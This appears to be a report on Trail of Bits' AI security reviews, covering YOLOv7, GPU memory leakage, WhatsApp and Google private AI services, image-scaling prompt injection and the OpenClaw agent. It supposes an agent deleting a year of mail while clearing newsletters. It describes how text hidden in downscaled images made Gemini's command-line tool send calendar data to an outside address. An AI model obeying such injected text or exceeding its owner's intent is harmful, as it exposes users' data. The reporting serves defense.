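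YOLOv7 also lacked automated tests, which the reviewers thought would have caught several of the flaws. One medium-severity finding was that a malformed image could make the program divide by zero and stop. That failure would be a nuisance in photo album software, but it could leave a car that relied on YOLOv7 unable to detect what was on the road.

### A configuration file that runs as code

YOLOv7 reads the design of its neural network from a text file. Each line gives a layer's type and settings, so a researcher can try a new design by editing the file instead of the program. The program converts the name of each layer type into the corresponding piece of software with Python's eval function, which runs text as Python code.

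This works well when the text is the name of a layer, but eval will also run any other code, and YOLOv7 didn't check the text first. An attacker could replace one layer's settings with a command, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and have the command run when the victim started training. People often download these files from the internet along with models and datasets, and few would expect a list of layers to be dangerous.

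An attentive user could open the file and notice the command. The reviewers found that an attacker could also exploit the same flaw through a pretrained model, which carries its own copy of the network design. The command would be much harder to see there.

The reviewers recommended removing eval. For instance, a program could look up each name in a fixed list of layer types and reject anything else. Trail of Bits also proposed a rewrite in which each design would be ordinary program code, with no need to interpret a text file.

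### Model differentials

Another finding concerns how developers prepare a trained model for use. YOLOv7 relies on a PyTorch feature called tracing, which runs the model on an example input, records the operations the model performs, and saves the recording as the version to deploy.

A recording captures only what happened on that one run. If a model handles bright and dark images differently, and the developer traces it with a photograph taken at noon, the recording will contain only the steps for bright images, and the deployed model will apply them at night as well. The reviewers call the resulting differences between the original and traced models "model differentials". YOLOv7's code contained several features that tracing is known to record wrongly, including steps that depend on the input. According to Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, the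 team confirmed the problem by producing an input for which the two models gave different outputs.

An attacker could exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well when people test it but misbehaves once they have traced it. The reviewers rated the flaw medium. It may deserve more attention from anyone concerned with safety, because it can cause harm without an attacker. If a developer measures the original model's accuracy and then deploys the traced version, the measurements may not apply to it. The reviewers didn't find out how often the two versions disagree on ordinary images, so the practical effect could be anything from negligible to serious.

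They advised developers to compare the two versions before deployment and, in the longer term, to use a newer PyTorch feature that makes such differences less likely.

### The verdict and the maintainers' silence

Crighton and colleagues concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for applications that are security-critical or must keep running, such as autonomous vehicles. Trail of Bits added that it wasn't criticising the researchers who wrote YOLOv7, an academic prototype, and that such prototypes aren't meant for production. This is fair, because the responsibility lies mainly with companies that put a research program into a product without checking it.

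The verdict applies to the code as published. A carmaker that trained its own model, wrote its own configuration files and accepted neither from outsiders would avoid most of the serious attacks, though its program would still have no tests and might crash on a bad image. The firm similarly advised existing users not to let end users supply datasets, models or configuration files until someone had improved the code.

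Trail of Bits contacted the maintainers four times between May and July 2023, first to invite them to take part and later to report the flaws, but received no reply. It had planned to publish on 21 August but waited until 15 November, when it also posted the flaws, all still unfixed, on the project's public issue list.

It is unclear whether anyone has fixed the flaws since. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an update to the project's code on 1 May 2024, but that doesn't show what changed. The project then had 1,499 open issues, which suggests the maintainers weren't keeping up with reports. Anyone still using YOLOv7 should assume the flaws remain unless they have checked their own copy.

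### What the auditors did not test

Neither audit measured whether a model's outputs were accurate or safe. This was a reasonable limit for safetensors, because the library is meant to store numbers and return them unchanged. A valid file can hold a model that someone has trained to ignore stop signs. The library also doesn't reject infinite values, and Hugging Face documented this behavior after the auditors pointed it out.

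The omission matters more for YOLOv7, because the reviewers mentioned autonomous vehicles in their verdict. They had no time to compare the program's many model components with the papers describing them, so they couldn't say whether the code correctly implemented the published designs. They also didn't measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian, or define the conditions in which it should work (its ODD). They objected to using it in a car because of software crashes and attackers. Even after fixing all 12 findings, a carmaker would need separate tests to learn whether the program detects cyclists at dusk.

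## Reviews of AI hardware, private AI services and agents

The flaws in safetensors and YOLOv7 were in publicly available code. From 2024, much of Trail of Bits' published AI work dealt with what a model relies on or can access, such as the chip it runs on, the company that hosts it, or an email account.

### What a program leaves behind in a graphics chip

Most AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which can do thousands of small calculations at once. A program running on a GPU, called a kernel, divides its work among groups of threads, and each group keeps intermediate results in a small area of fast local memory. When the kernel finishes, the chip gives the same memory to the next kernel, which may belong to somebody else's program, and some chips did this without first erasing the old contents.

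In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed how to exploit this. The attacker's kernel reserves as much local memory as it can, writes nothing to it, and copies out whatever is already there. Trail of Bits said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that such a program can be shorter than ten lines. The attack also worked across containers, which cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart on a shared machine.

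Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) lists Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination as the makers of affected chips. The researchers saw no leak on chips from Nvidia, Intel or Arm. Nvidia supplies most of the GPUs in AI data centres, so the largest chatbots were probably safe, and the flaw mattered more for people running models on their own phones and computers.

According to SC Media, one AMD card, the Radeon RX 7900 XT, leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time a kernel ran, or about 181 megabytes for each question put to a language model. To turn this into readable text, the researchers targeted the model's last layer, which turns a list of numbers into a score for every word the model might produce next. Their listener captured those numbers. The victim was using an open model, whose parameters are public, so the listener could repeat the layer's calculation and get the same word.

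It recovered most of the answer, with some mistakes, but an eavesdropper could still follow the conversation. TechRepublic reports that the listener produced "Facebook" where the model had written a similar name, such as "Google" or "Amazon". Models represent related words with similar numbers, which probably explains why a slightly damaged capture gave a related word instead of gibberish.

The attacker needs a program on the victim's machine that listens while the victim uses the model, so an internet connection alone is not enough. The attacker could run the program through a malicious phone app or as another customer on a shared server.

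Apple had fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked data when the researchers retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm patched some devices, and Imagination had issued a fix to its customers in December 2023. AMD planned a new mode that would clear local memory between programs, but administrators would have to switch it on.

Developers who couldn't wait would have to change every kernel that used local memory so that it wiped the memory before finishing. They would then have to check that the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, hadn't removed the wiping. Compilers often delete instructions that seem to have no effect, such as erasing data that won't be read again.

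Trail of Bits did this research without a client and published it in full, including the attack code. The research concerns only security, because the listener copies the model's answer without changing it. It also shows a limit of the code reviews in the previous section. Reading the program that ran the language model would not have revealed this flaw, which was in how the GPU handled that program's memory.

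### How a server can prove what it runs

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. That makes it awkward to offer AI features such as summaries of unread messages, because the models are too large for most phones and a server has to read a message to summarise it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built Private Processing to let its servers process messages without Meta seeing them.

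The service depends on trusted execution environments, parts of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including software controlled by its owner. Meta uses AMD's SEV-SNP technology. It divides a server's memory into encrypted segments, and only the virtual machine using a segment can read it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can start and stop them but can't decrypt their memory.

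Isolation doesn't protect messages if the isolated program leaks them. Meta could, in principle, write a program that copied every message to an ordinary database and run it in the protected memory. The user's phone therefore needs remote attestation, which is proof of what software a server runs.

When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the machine's software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD processor and that the fingerprint matches an approved version of the software. If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the messages so that only the protected machine can read them, then sends them.

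This establishes which program is running, but someone still has to verify that the program does what its maker promises. Trail of Bits had discussed a related difficulty in *PCC* (2024), when Apple announced its own private AI service. Its example was machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model. Questioning the model cannot prove that the data is gone, so an auditor has to examine the code that removed it. The firm thought Apple's custom, proprietary technology would make such audits much harder.

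### What WhatsApp's attestation failed to prove

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review Private Processing, and the firm spent 12 person-weeks on it, twice as many as on safetensors and YOLOv7 combined. The full public report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

One high-severity issue was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness. A signed fingerprint proves that a server ran the approved software at some point, but not that it is running it now. An attacker who broke into one server and stole the keys that protect its connections could keep presenting an attestation from before the break-in, and phones would accept it. The usual remedy is for the phone to send a new random number each time and for the processor to include that number in what it signs, so that an old attestation would contain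 the wrong number.

Another problem was that the attestation didn't tie the server to Meta. It could prove that an approved program was running on a genuine AMD processor, but anybody can buy one. An attacker could set up a server at home, run the approved software on it, and pass the check. The attacker could then open the case and tamper with the hardware, which would be much harder inside one of Meta's data centres. To prevent this, Meta would need a list of the individual chips it owns, and phones would have to reject all others.

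Two more of the eight involved missing checks by the phone or server. The processor's firmware (its built-in software) reports its own version number, and the phone didn't compare that number with the one in the chip's certificate, so out-of-date firmware with known flaws might have passed as current. The servers running the language models also didn't verify the attestation from their Nvidia GPUs, so a protected processor could have sent messages to an unverified graphics chip.

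A malicious hypervisor could also attack the protected machine through the settings it supplied at startup. The reviewers found that it could do this with environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, one of these variables can make a program load additional code. If the fingerprint covers the program but not its settings, the attack will not change the fingerprint.

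The medium-severity issues mostly concerned anonymity. Private Processing uses a protocol called Oblivious HTTP, in which a relay run by another company passes on each request. That company can see who sent the request but can't read it, and Meta's servers process the request without receiving the sender's identity. The reviewers found that changing the encryption keys could undo this separation. If Meta gave one person a key that nobody else had, it could identify that person as the sender of any request using the key.

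A medium rating may understate the problem, because anonymity also protects the rest of the system. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes the danger in Apple's similar service. If an operator can identify a user's request, they can send it to a compromised server, so an attacker needs to control only one server to spy on a chosen person. If nobody can tell users apart, the attacker gets a random sample of requests and must compromise many servers to have a good chance of reaching the target.

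Some of the less serious issues were specific to language models. The service didn't disguise the length of the model's output, so someone watching the encrypted traffic could estimate it. The servers also stored their models as pickle files, a format Trail of Bits had been warning about since 2021. The reviewers rated the pickle issue informational, presumably because an attacker would first have to replace one of Meta's own models.

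These ratings describe the service as the reviewers found it. The firm's list of issues leaves out Meta's fixes, which the full report covers, so the list isn't a reliable description of WhatsApp today.

All 28 issues concern security or privacy. None covers summarization errors, such as turning "don't take the tablets" into "take the tablets", which could hurt somebody even with no attacker involved. Trail of Bits files the review under application security instead of AI, which may be one reason its AI service page includes so few public engagements.

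### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has built a similar service for its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that the data will be accessible to the user and "no one else, not even Google". The phone connects to a server protected by AMD's technology, which connects to servers with Google's own AI chips. In what Google describes as transitive trust, the phone checks the first server, and the system admits the others only after they pass attestation. Such a chain is convenient, but one unchecked component can make it insecure, as unverified GPUs could have done in WhatsApp's system.

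Another security firm, NCC Group, had earlier spent 100 person-days (about 20 person-weeks) reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, according to its *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review*. Its ten consultants began with the overall architecture and then examined selected components, including the attestation between servers and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Even with that much time, they didn't review all of the code.

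Trail of Bits has since worked on Google Private AI Compute too. The firm's online library page *SafeTensors* (2023) lists a September 2026 review titled "Google Private AI Compute, Secure Server-Side Memory" as related work.

### Instructions hidden in a picture

Private Processing and Private AI Compute are meant to keep outsiders away from the user's data. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an outsider puts instructions in material that an AI system will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts, but the model may still follow instructions in the outside material.

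In August 2025 Trail of Bits researchers Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain published a way to hide such instructions in a picture. To save computing power, AI products often shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. The hidden words appear only in the smaller version, so they reach the model while the user sees an ordinary photograph.

The trick depends on how the software shrinks the picture. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping one pixel in every 16 and discarding the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can colour them to spell out a message and leave the others unchanged. At full size, the changed pixels are scattered among many ordinary ones and are easy to miss.

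Other common methods, bilinear and bicubic, calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. The attacker has to solve for small changes that produce the right average, and dark areas of a picture are good places to hide them. Programs implement these methods slightly differently, so the researchers first sent test patterns to a product to work out which implementation it used. They released a tool, Anamorpher, that makes these pictures.

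The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. It also worked on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In one demonstration, the researchers connected the Gemini command-line tool to Zapier, a service that links applications, and gave the tool a picture. Text hidden in the picture made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address. The tool didn't ask the user first because the setup allowed it to use Zapier without confirmation.

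The researchers' first recommendation was to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink pictures. If a product must shrink them, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. They also wanted products to ask for explicit confirmation before any sensitive action, particularly when text in a picture might have prompted it.

User confirmation is probably the most useful of these defenses. A preview helps someone who uploads one photograph and looks at it, but not when an agent opens hundreds of pictures unattended. Changes to image processing don't stop an attacker who writes visible instructions on a web page. Confirmation works against all of these attacks, as long as the product doesn't ask so often that people approve everything without reading.

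This was again the firm's own research, and Trail of Bits lists a talk on it, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*. It is a security problem because an attacker has to make the picture, but the harm comes from the model doing something its user never wanted, rather than from a crash or a stolen password. Asking the user before a sensitive action would also catch some cases where the model misinterpreted a request.

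### OpenClaw

Prompt injection is more dangerous when an agent can do more. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, backed by OpenAI, that people connect to their own files, accounts and messaging apps. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, investigated it in February and stressed that it can make decisions and act on a user's systems without continuous human oversight. Malicious instructions can reach it through web results, messages or third-party add-ons called "skills".

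An attacker may not need a flaw in the code. If a user lets an agent read and send email, a stranger could email it instructions to forward any password reset links. Reading and forwarding email are both within the agent's permissions, so permission checks alone would not block them.

The Trail of Bits library lists a review of OpenClaw dated September 2026. The review was part of Patch the Planet, a programme the firm runs with OpenAI, in which engineers use AI models to look for flaws in open-source software and then help its volunteer maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs from the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects.

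The available figures for OpenClaw come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account of the review. According to the summary, there were 24 confirmed vulnerabilities (two high severity, 16 medium and six low), and the developers had fixed everything that needed action.

If the summary is right, many of the flaws concerned permissions. Some restrictions were lost when the agent carried out a request in several steps. In other cases, the software checked permission for one thing and then acted on another. Withdrawing permission also had to affect tasks already under way, because a user who disconnects a mailbox won't expect a running job to keep reading it.

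OpenAI backs the agent and is Trail of Bits' partner in the programme, and the reviewers used OpenAI's Codex software to help find the flaws. These ties are a reason to prefer the full report to a summary of the project's own account, but not to dismiss the results, which Trail of Bits staff checked.

The fixes also protect only the people who install them. SecurityWeek warned early in 2026 that attackers were exploiting known flaws in old versions of OpenClaw that many people still used, and that many other users had probably set the agent up insecurely. The OpenClaw project has tried to reduce the damage from such mistakes by keeping passwords and other secrets out of the agent's prompts and logs.

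Better permissions limit the harm an agent can do, whether it is under attack or has misunderstood its owner. An agent can't delete a folder it has no access to. But an agent with full access to a mailbox, asked to clear out old newsletters, could delete a year of correspondence without exceeding its permissions. OpenClaw can also use Guardian, a Codex feature that checks actions one at a time. Guardian could stop the deletion, but only if it identifies it as unintended.
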